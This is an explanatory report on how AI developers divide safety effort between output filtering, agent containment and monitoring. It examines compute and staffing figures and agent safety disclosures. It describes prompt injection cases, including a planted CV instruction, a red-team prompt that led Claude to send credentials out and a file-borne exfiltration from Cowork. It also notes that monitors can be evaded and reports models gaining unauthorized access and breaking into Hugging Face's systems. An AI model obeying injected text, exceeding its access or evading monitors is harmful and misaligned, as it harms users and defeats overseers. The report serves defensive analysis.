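# How AI laboratories divide effort between filtering outputs and containing agents

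## Content filtering and agent containment explained

AI developers have two main ways of keeping their systems from doing harm. Content filtering checks the text a model reads or writes and blocks, refuses or rewrites what it classifies as harmful. Containment limits what a system can read, change or connect to, and relies on something other than the model to enforce those limits, such as an operating system, a network proxy or a virtual machine. When language models only answered questions, developers relied mainly on filtering, because text was all a chatbot could produce. Containment became pressing once laboratories began to sell agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account to act over many steps.

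### What changes when a model uses tools

A language model cannot run anything by itself. In *From model to agent*, the OpenAI engineers Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain that a model with tools only proposes a call, such as a command for the computer's shell. Separate software runs the command and feeds the output back to the model, which proposes the next step. The loop repeats until the model answers without asking for another command. Because proposal and execution are separate steps, a developer can put a control between them that does not depend on the model's judgment.

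The loop also brings text from strangers, such as web pages, emails and files, into the same context as the user's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which attackers make the agent serve them by planting instructions in material it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's system to approve it. He doubts that anyone will fully fix the problem, because databases can keep instructions and data apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it.

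The harm an injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. "Blast radius" is security engineers' term for the most damage an agent could do with its access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by agencies from five countries, describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access and can approve payments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the same injection would do little harm through a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions.

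Judging controls also requires a threat model, a description of who or what may cause harm, how, and to whom. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the threat model for a coding agent includes attackers, honest mistakes, a model with goals of its own, and overeager actions, which are harmful or unauthorized steps that an agent takes to finish its task though nobody asked for them.

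### One coding agent, from request to network call

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The example below combines controls that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for their own products, and few real sessions would use all of them.

The request first reaches the model. At this stage, the developer's protections are the model's training and any classifier (a model that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe) that screens the prompt.

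Next the agent opens files and runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for its code. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the manual page for its coding agent Claude Code, sandboxed commands can by default read most of the computer but write only inside the project folder. The operating system enforces this limit, so it also applies to every program that a command starts. This matters because, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains, an application can inspect a command before it starts but cannot see what the command launches afterwards.

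Anthropic runs a probe over the file contents, web pages and command output that an agent reads. If something looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning before the agent sees the result. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier also examines shell commands and other riskier actions before they run, while read-only tools and edits inside the project skip this check.

The test script then tries to download a package, which is subject to egress control, the rules on which outside systems a program may send data to and with which credentials. Claude Code's sandboxed traffic must pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy checks the requested domain against an approved list. In OpenAI's hosted version, Xu and colleagues write, the model and its container hold only placeholders for passwords and keys. The proxy inserts the real ones when a request goes to an approved destination,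 so the agent cannot leak them.

Finally, the agent submits its fix to the shared code repository. For the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a go-between service that holds the real credential, while the sandbox has only a limited one. Before attaching the real credential, the service checks, among other things, that the change is going to the permitted branch. This is privilege separation, which means dividing a system so that the part exposed to untrusted material lacks the authority to do serious harm. David C passes on a simple version of the principle from an online discussion, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

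Monitoring can happen alongside all of these steps. It means watching the agent's reasoning, actions or network traffic in order to raise an alert or stop a run.

### Less likely, or impossible while the boundary holds

Some of these controls make a harmful action less likely, while others make it impossible as long as a boundary holds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise that shows the difference. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier had nothing unusual to catch because the instruction came from the user. A rule against sending data to unknown addresses would have blocked the transfer whatever the reason for it, and limits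 on file access could have kept Claude from reading the credentials.

Probabilistic controls are also vulnerable because attackers can try repeatedly. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that a gatekeeper that correctly refuses access 99% of the time leaves 1% to exploit. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would get through at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. On one prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

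Newer results are better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a commissioned test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three later Claude models running in auto mode. This is a strong result, but it does not rule out successful attacks. Zero successes in 720 independent runs would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and these runs were not fully independent because they repeated 72 scenarios ten times each.

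Containment boundaries can also have flaws. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, could send data to only a short list of addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files through the approved address to the attacker's account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only the session's own credential.

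Containment can also have more ordinary gaps. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools, which follow separate permission rules. According to Anthropic, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Containment therefore makes an action impossible only if the boundary is switched on, covers the route the agent uses, and has rules that permit only what their designers meant to permit.

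Filters and containment boundaries also fail differently. A filter misses some attempts, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A flawed boundary fails every time for anyone who knows the flaw, until the developer fixes it and closes that particular route. The software blogger Martin Alderson uses this difference to distinguish AI safety work from conventional security, where he says a patch that works 99.99% of the time would not count as a patch.

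Filters have an advantage over fixed containment rules, which cannot tell what an action is for. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. The user may have wanted a summary sent, or an attacker may be stealing the contents. A simple rule struggles to distinguish the two, but a model that reads the conversation might be able to.

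### A rule for sorting controls

Anthropic sorts its defenses by the component they protect. The defenses for the environment, where the agent runs, are sandboxes, virtual machines, file boundaries and egress controls. Those for the model are system prompts (standing instructions from the developer), classifiers, probes that read its internal activity, and changes to its training. The third component, external content, is everything that arrives through connectors, plugins and web search.

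Dividing defenses into environment, model and external content works well as a design checklist, but it makes effort hard to count because the third category mixes containment and filtering. Environment defenses are containment and model defenses are mostly filtering. For external content, Anthropic recommends both scanning what a tool returns and limiting what the tool may do, for example by giving an agent read-only access to a database. Google's division is better suited to counting. Díaz and colleagues separate fixed rules that run outside the model's reasoning, such as an automatic block on purchases over $500, from defenses that use a model's judgment.

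Most controls can be sorted easily by what they inspect and where they are enforced. Content filtering evaluates what text means and blocks, refuses or changes something on that basis, wherever it runs. Containment compares a request for a resource with a fixed limit, using software outside any model. Monitoring observes and reports an action, which goes ahead unless someone intervenes.

| Control | What it inspects | Where enforcement happens | Category |
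|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on file writes | File path | Operating system | Containment |
| Egress allowlist | Destination, sometimes the credential | Proxy outside the sandbox | Containment |
| Go-between for code changes | Branch and credential | Service outside the sandbox | Containment, by privilege separation |
| Classifier on the user's prompt | Meaning of the text | A separate model's verdict | Content filtering |
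| Log of tool calls | Actions already taken | None until someone responds | Monitoring |

Four controls are harder to place.

**Refusal training** teaches a model to turn down certain requests, so the same network that would do the task decides whether to do it. It belongs with content filtering because the decision depends on what the request appears to mean and nothing outside the model backs it up. Christodorescu and colleagues write that training a model never to do something gives a guarantee that is "inherently conditional and statistical". The cost of refusal training is also hard to estimate, since the same training runs serve other purposes.

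A scanner on tool results is a form of content filtering because it judges text. It can look like part of the containment boundary because, in Claude Code and Cowork, the proxies that enforce file and network policy can also inspect what tools return. In auto mode, the scanner only adds a warning to suspect material, and the agent still reads it.

**A classifier that approves commands** is the most contestable case. The rule counts it as a filter, however well it performs, because it decides by interpreting what the user meant. It resembles containment in that it sits outside the agent, at the point of execution, and can stop an action outright. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real overeager actions, the classifier let 17% through, mostly because it took an earlier remark by the user as consent. It may still be far better than the person it replaces. In a later Anthropic test with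 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. (The two tests used different material, so the classifier's block rates of 83% and 89% do not show a trend.) If the classifier counted as containment, a laboratory could replace its sandbox with one and appear to have lost no containment.

OpenAI's equivalent uses a sandbox for containment and a reviewing model for filtering. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing model examined the 720 that needed to cross the sandbox boundary and refused seven. The OpenAI team does not expect this class of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

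**Monitoring of a model's reasoning** means reading the working notes a model writes before it acts. The monitor judges text, as a filter does, but it usually produces an alert, so under the rule it counts as monitoring. It would become a filter if a developer made it hold every action until it gave a verdict. Monitoring reasoning can also catch things that a check on actions misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent could submit a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which their reviewer does not check.

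Monitoring needs its own column, separate from filtering and containment, because its value depends on how people respond to alerts. Alderson points to an alert at OpenAI on June 27, 2026, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity by an agent under evaluation. Staff investigated and correctly identified the activity, and the run continued. Counting that tool as containment would credit OpenAI with a barrier, although the tool did not stop the agent. Counting reasoning monitors as filters would make a laboratory that invests in them appear too focused on content. Monitoring and containment can also conflict. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their detection software could not see inside Cowork, and the answer was that the virtual machine used to contain the agent also blocked the software.

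### What a right balance would mean

Equal spending on filtering and containment would be a poor target because systems differ in which they need more. A chatbot without tools has almost nothing to contain, and network rules can't stop it from telling a user how to make a poison. An agent with a company's credentials needs containment much more, and filtering its text does less to prevent harm. A short list of approved network addresses may take little work to write but make an agent much less useful, while a classifier needs new work for as long as attackers adapt.

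A better test of how a laboratory divides its effort is whether each control gets staff time, computing power, research and other resources in proportion to the harm it can prevent under a stated threat model, after allowing for what the other controls already stop. This allowance matters because controls overlap. A scanner for instructions to steal data adds little once an agent has no way to send data out. It adds a great deal when the agent's job is to read private mail and answer strangers, because the agent must then be able to send data out.

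## How much laboratories spend on each

OpenAI and Anthropic have published several figures on the resources they put into safety work, but the figures do not show how either company divides its effort between content filtering and containment. Three of them, 16%, 20% and 6%, are percentages of compute (computing power). They cover filtering, monitoring and safety research, each as a share of a different total. The best figure for containment is a headcount of about 150 engineers, some of whom worked on other things.

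### Compute for filters and monitors

OpenAI reported on October 29, 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of "total compute" in some recent launches. The figure appears in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two models that classify text against a written safety policy. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, to check its products' outputs.

This figure is for content filtering, and it is a peak. OpenAI says it often launches a model under stricter policies, uses relatively large amounts of compute to apply them, and adjusts the policies as it learns which risks are real. Checking the same product probably takes less compute a few months later. OpenAI does not define "total compute", but since the sentence is about launches, it most likely means the compute that runs the newly launched product. The same share of all the compute OpenAI uses would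 be a far larger amount.

The 16% may also leave out some filtering. Small, fast classifiers choose which content Safety Reasoner examines, and OpenAI trains its main models to reason about safety policies while they answer. Both use compute, and OpenAI does not say whether it counted either. The figure may include some work that is closer to monitoring, because OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait.

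The 20% figure covers only monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system for monitoring its models during training and testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more compute. These can page staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run a model, as opposed to updating its weights), with large differences between workloads.

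The overhead is therefore measured as a share of only the work that the system covers. OpenAI requires monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. It also requires monitoring for all tool use by Astra, a stronger model that was unreleased at the time. The list does not include ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

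OpenAI gave the 20% figure for monitoring, but news coverage described it more broadly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, presents it as the average burden of the new security controls on parts of training. OpenAI also introduced stronger sandboxes and network isolation that summer, but it gave no percentage for those.

Anthropic has published counts of what its monitors do, which the Chinese technology news site IT Home (IT之家) summarizes in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Out of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, a real-time system blocked about 0.002%, or one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer. Anthropic therefore appears to have automated nearly all of the reviewing, but these counts do not measure how much effort or money the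 system takes. The two systems also belong in different categories if the real-time one decides what to block by interpreting the action. That would make it a filter, although Anthropic reports it under oversight of agents.

### Compute for safety research

Anthropic's 6% comes from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. It covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic justified including compute by calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

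From July 13 to July 20, 2026, IT之家 reports, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. Within the part of that research that AI carries out, the safety share was about 12%. (A later article, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, describes the 12% as AI-driven work's share of all research compute. The two reports agree on the 6%.)

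Safety research does not fit any of the three categories of control. It might include studying better classifiers, trying to break a sandbox, or working to understand a model's internal activity, and Anthropic's 6% does not separate these. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability. The estimate also excludes a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers, so it does not cover running content filters, which OpenAI's 16% measures.

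Anthropic warns that the share is a poor guide to its overall effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. The warning serves the company's interests, but it is sound, since a researcher can spend a month reading transcripts of an agent's mistakes and use almost no compute. The figure also covers only one week, so a large training run that started or ended that week could have changed it.

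### The engineers Anthropic moved in April 2026

The most concrete evidence of effort on containment concerns staffing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide drive that Anthropic's security team began in early April. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

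If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, the drive took about 37 engineer-years, not counting the researchers. This is a rough upper limit, since some teams probably finished sooner. Anthropic does not say how many engineers it employed in total, so this figure cannot be converted to a share of its workforce.

Most of the results that Anthropic lists are limits on access:

- Fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.
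- Computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default.
- Internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.
- The isolated environments that run the company's workloads are tighter.
- The company has retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services.

The work also gave Anthropic better visibility into what happens on its machines, which counts as monitoring. But not all 150 engineers should be counted as working to contain agents. Some worked on reliability and privacy, and Anthropic was also worried about well-resourced outsiders trying to steal its models. The same block on outbound traffic can stop both a thief and a misbehaving agent, so even Anthropic might struggle to divide the engineers' hours between security against outsiders and containment of agents.

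The drive also shows that headcount is a poor measure of coverage, because a laboratory can put a lot of labor into containment and still leave a gap where its agents have the fewest other safeguards. Anthropic writes that the work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, which is where its models gained unauthorized access to real systems in the incidents it reported in July.

In the spring, Anthropic undertook another large effort that fits none of the three categories. For about a month, it froze all changes to its production training environments, the tasks on which models practice during reinforcement learning. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them. This work aims to change what the model tends to do, so a count of filters and sandboxes would not include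 it, though it might prevent some of the same harm.

After the July incidents, the effort became even harder to sort into filtering and containment. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test environment, which is a filter. It also ran automated monitors over past transcripts, moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Counting all of this as "sandbox security" would overstate how much effort went into containment.

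### OpenAI's paused training and its Preparedness team

The public evidence for OpenAI is mostly about delays. After its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. That month OpenAI also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while staff hardened and attacked their own research environments and extended monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

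OpenAI writes that this took "substantial engineering work" and "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no headcount, no budget and no estimate of the delay beyond the two weeks. The pause made time for both containment and monitoring, so it can't be assigned to either one. Forlini reports that outside experts guessed OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million of compute to investigate the July break-in. That estimate doesn't include the cost of prevention.

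Outsiders can infer little from team names, as a dispute about OpenAI's organization shows. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. On August 18 a spokesperson denied this, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. TNW notes that both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for particular risks.

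According to TNW's article, specialists who sit with the engineers may get their warnings acted on sooner, but no single team now sees every risk together. The reorganization provides almost no evidence of how much effort goes into this work, because nobody appears to have lost a job and there is no count of the hours spent on it before or after. It does make effort harder to measure in future, since someone could at least ask how many people were on a named team.

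### Anthropic's remark about "the most effort"

In its article on how it contains Claude, Anthropic writes that containment is where its engineering "has devoted the most effort". Out of context, this seems to mean that Anthropic puts more work into containment than into filtering.

When Anthropic says that containment received the most effort, it is making a narrower comparison, between containment and human approval. The passage describes containment and supervision as two ways to limit the damage an agent can do. Claude Code originally relied on supervision, asking the user to approve each step. This disappointed the company because users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up.

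Most content filtering is outside that comparison. Anthropic begins the article by splitting risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It credits safeguards and model training with reducing the likelihood, then turns to damage. Refusal training and the classifiers that screen prompts and answers help reduce the likelihood. The comparison does include one filter, auto mode's classifier, which Anthropic presents as a remedy for tired users. So the sentence supports the claim that containment took more engineering than human approval and its automated replacement.

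The remark is also limited to "Anthropic engineering." The article is about the engineering of three agent products, and it is unclear whether the phrase includes the researchers who train Claude to refuse or the staff who run its misuse classifiers. The remark still has some value because it comes from people who built both kinds of control for the same products, and it fits their account of where the work went. They write that before code execution launched in Claude's chat product, the preparation was mostly traditional security work, such as network configuration and authentication between internal services.

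### Why 16%, 20% and 6% cannot be added

The table sets out the main figures with their dates and denominators.

| Figure | Date | Share of what | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: up to 16% | Published October 29, 2025 | "Total compute" in some launches, not defined further | Content filtering |
| OpenAI: roughly 20% | Published August 18, 2026 | Inference compute being monitored | Monitoring |
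| Anthropic's figure, in IT之家: about 6% | July 13–20, 2026 | Compute for AI research and development | Safety research, which is none of the three |
| Anthropic: roughly 150 product engineers | From April 2026 | No total given | Containment, with some monitoring, reliability and privacy |
| OpenAI: two-week pause | Reported August 18, 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Containment and monitoring |

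Suppose all three percentages were true of one laboratory in the same week, when it used 1,000 units of compute. A newly launched product used 50 units, of which 16%, or 8 units, went to safety reasoning. Monitored agent runs used 100 units, and the monitors used another 20% on top of that, or 20 units. Research and development used 600 units, of which 6%, or 36 units, went to safety research. If none of these uses overlap, safety took 64 units, or 6.4% of the total.

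If the launched product instead uses 300 units and the monitored runs use 400, with everything else unchanged, safety reasoning takes 48 units, monitoring 80 and safety research 36, for a total of 164 units, or 16.4%. The three published percentages are the same in both cases, and adding them gives 42%, which is wrong in both.

The percentages also don't show whether OpenAI uses more compute for monitoring than for filtering. The 20% for monitoring is an overhead, meaning 20 units on top of every 100 monitored. That is 16.7% of the combined 120 units, almost the same as the 16% for filtering. The two figures also cover different work. The filtering figure describes the most heavily checked launches of 2025, while the monitoring figure describes the typical overhead across selected research workloads in 2026. Which takes more compute depends on the size of those workloads, which OpenAI has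 not published.

Using the 16% and 6% figures to rank the two companies is worse, because the 16% covers the filters OpenAI runs, while the 6% covers Anthropic's research and by design excludes the filters Anthropic runs.

### What compute figures leave out

Even a complete account of compute would understate the effort that goes into containment. A classifier uses compute each time it reads a message, for as long as the product exists. A rule that blocks outbound traffic may take weeks to design and test, but then uses almost no compute. A sandbox uses more, but much of it is on ordinary processors, while compute accounts usually count hours on the specialized chips that run AI models. Suppose one laboratory uses 10% of its compute for classifiers while another has 50 engineers rebuild its network over six months. A compute report would show a large safety effort at the first laboratory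 and none at the second.

Compute figures also leave out the inconvenience and redesign work that containment can cause. Anthropic first built Cowork so that the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine. Whenever the machine failed to start, the product was unusable and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside the machine and kept only code execution inside, a change it judged to reduce security only slightly. It also moved locally installed connectors out, partly because they kept breaking when the virtual machine updated.

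The equivalent loss at OpenAI is research that did not happen. A workload that waits for a safer environment uses no compute, so the most disruptive containment measure of the summer would be visible, if at all, as idle chips.

Containment can save users time. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent could work inside the boundary without asking. A fair estimate of spending on containment would subtract the time saved. The division between engineers' time and compute may also shift. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and it is building automated attacks to test its own boundaries continuously. Anthropic already has its models look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. As that work grows, more of the spending on containment will go to compute, so a rise in the percentage of compute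 used for containment could reflect either a change in method or a change in effort.

The gap matters for policy because some reformers want to regulate safety effort through compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. In Gan's own economic model, safety compute builds knowledge that lowers the risk of catastrophe. Gan uses the model to examine whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends on how much customers would gain from finishing the development of frontier AI sooner. If they would gain a lot, taking the compute from them is the smaller sacrifice.

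That is a reasonable way to model research, but a rule requiring laboratories to devote a minimum share of compute would not count the work of engineers who isolate a network. A company could meet the minimum while its agents ran with open internet access.

### Other laboratories and company accounts

All of these figures come from two companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* provides an indirect measure for Google DeepMind by estimating the share of safety work in the research output of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The analysis uses a Google model to judge from each title whether the work is about safety, and tracks the share over time. Comparisons between the companies are unreliable, because listing a paper in an index is a lower bar than putting a post on the front page of a company's website. The analysis also gives each title the same weight whether the work took a week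 or a year, and it omits sandboxes that engineers build without publishing anything. The effort that Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers put into either kind of control is best treated as unknown rather than low.

Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in their financial filings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, is dated October 26, 2026. On its cover, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, in its case the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty does not require Anthropic to spend a particular amount on safety, or on sandboxes specifically.

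In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised, $131 billion still on hand, and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. With that much cash, Anthropic could easily afford to hire another 150 security engineers. Skilled people, compute and time are probably scarcer than money, and the April drive took all three from other work. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing to sound like a normal company. If he is right, companies will tend to understate their safety effort in documents for investors, just as they have reason to emphasize it in their safety posts.

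### What a usable disclosure would list

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for reporting compute. It is meant to let outsiders verify that a company has slowed its work on capabilities. Each company would log every workload with its chip-hours, owner and other details, convert different chips to a common unit, and sort the workloads into categories. It would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

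Their example, with invented numbers, has 64% of compute going to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, and 2% to customer use that feeds back into training. Safeguard classifiers and research without significant benefits for capabilities take 4% each, and 7% is idle. All the shares have the same denominator, unlike the published figures. The log would also link each monitoring workload to the workloads it monitors, so a reader could convert OpenAI's 20% into a share of the company's total.

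Dean and Larsen's proposal has two weaknesses for judging the balance between filtering and containment. It defines safeguard classifiers as monitors that check for misuse, which puts filters that block and monitors that alert in the same category. It also has no separate category for containment, since a sandboxed agent's compute would count under whatever task the agent was doing. Neither choice is a mistake given what they want to verify.

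Their proposal does not cover labor, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests measures that would help, including how researchers allocate their time and how much research spending goes to capital compared with labor. Combining the two approaches, a disclosure that could answer the question would state, for one period:

- total compute in a common unit, with separate lines for filters that can block and monitors that only alert
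- which workloads each monitor covers, and how much agent activity no monitor covers
- staff time on filtering, containment and monitoring, including people on temporary assignment, beside the total for technical staff
- training runs, evaluations and product features that the company paused or dropped for the sake of isolation, and for how long
- the share of agent runs that take place in a sandbox with outbound traffic blocked by default, with third-party evaluations listed separately
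- how the company counts work that serves more than one purpose

The last item can greatly change the result. Anthropic left dual-purpose work out of its safety share, and Dean and Larsen would likewise count anything that benefits capabilities as capabilities work. This makes it harder to inflate the safety share by relabeling. Containment needs a separate rule because the same network block protects model weights from thieves and the internet from agents. Reporting such work once, under a heading for shared security, would be more honest than forcing a split.

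Companies would have an incentive to distort the numbers if regulators or investors relied on them. Dean and Larsen propose that each report describe about 30 projects not classified as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute were mislabeled and the descriptions made this obvious, the sample would reveal at least one mislabeled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabeled, the chance would fall to about 45%. They also want companies to report where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers and later through financial disclosures or direct regulation.

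Even with stronger auditing, they expect an error of around 6% when a company is trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the entire 4% for safeguard classifiers in their example. An audit could therefore confirm that a company has slowed down without being precise enough to show whether it had doubled its spending on filters.

Some of this information would help attackers, especially a list of agent workloads that run without a sandbox or a monitor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* allows for sharing sensitive metrics only with governments or outside auditors. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and those evaluators could check such a list in private. A company could publish its total staff time on each kind of control without showing anyone where to attack.

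## What researchers study and what agent developers disclose

Because most budgets are private, outsiders have to rely on two indirect measures: the controls developers document for their agents, and the defenses researchers write papers about. Neither is a good measure of effort, although both initially appear to favor filtering. Among 30 prominent agents, 21 have some documented guardrail and 9 have documented sandboxing, but this gap almost disappears when the same controls are sorted by what they do. In one review of research on agent security, two-thirds of the papers concern attacks through what an agent reads, and fewer than 5% concern tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escape. However, one large survey of papers can be interpreted as favoring either filtering or containment.

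### Thirty agents and their safety documents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded what developers disclose about 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They did not test how the agents behave. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries but made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The Index describes the agents as they were on December 31, 2025.

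Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, that makes 240 safety fields, and the annotators found no public information for 135. Information was missing for 66% of fields for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a developer's report on a system's safety and testing, though one of the Index's case studies counts only two. Most other chat agents rely on documents about the underlying model, which do not cover the tools and permissions added to it.

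The figure of 135 is a poor measure of the balance between filtering and containment, since six of the eight fields concern testing or incidents. The guardrail and sandboxing fields are more useful. Staufer and colleagues found documented guardrails for 21 of the 30 agents and documented sandboxing or virtual machines for 9, mainly command-line tools for developers and browser agents. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents had options for setting up guardrails but no documented containment.

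Comparing the 21 agents that have guardrails with the 9 that have sandboxes exaggerates the lead of filtering, because the Index counts more than filters as "guardrails". Counted separately, 7 agents have defenses against prompt injection, 8 limit what their tools may do, and 9 have sandboxes, which is close to even. The tool limits are a form of containment if software outside the model enforces them.

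HubSpot's Breeze, a builder for business agents, constrains agents mainly through tool permissions and user roles, and most of what they can reach is a company's own databases and customer records. Staufer and colleagues call this a "natural sandbox". A tally of headings could still misleadingly list Breeze as having guardrails but no sandbox.

The Index also undercounts filtering, because it records only features specific to the agent, not those of the underlying model. Nearly all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which already have refusal training. The Index is therefore better evidence of which controls agent developers document adding themselves, and it shows that few document adding any particular control.

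What a company discloses can also differ from what it deploys. It may run a good sandbox and never describe it, or describe one that customers have to switch on. To allow for the first possibility, Staufer and colleagues mark a field "None found" when they found no information and "None" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent. The counts also depend on how hard annotators look and how they code what they find. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a February 2026 announcement of the Index, listed 198 of the 1,350 fields as empty. The paper presented in June lists 227 for the same cut-off date.

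The Index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, so it does not cover the research and evaluation systems involved in the July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### One hundred agents, scored by a security company

On June 3, 2026, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) published a larger assessment, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, which gives numerical scores to 100 production agents in ten classes. They describe the project as independent and vendor-neutral, and its contributors include people from Cisco, CrowdStrike and the US standards agency NIST. But Adversa AI, a security company with which all three are affiliated, leads the project. The company has a commercial interest in buyers worrying about agent security, though it publishes its scoring rules.

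According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, each agent gets three scores, all based on its default settings:

- Attack surface (A, from 1 to 10) covers ten routes by which someone could compromise the agent, such as outside documents, memory and tools. Published vulnerabilities raise the score.
- Blast radius (B, from 1 to 10) covers six kinds of access, including code execution, network connections and credentials.
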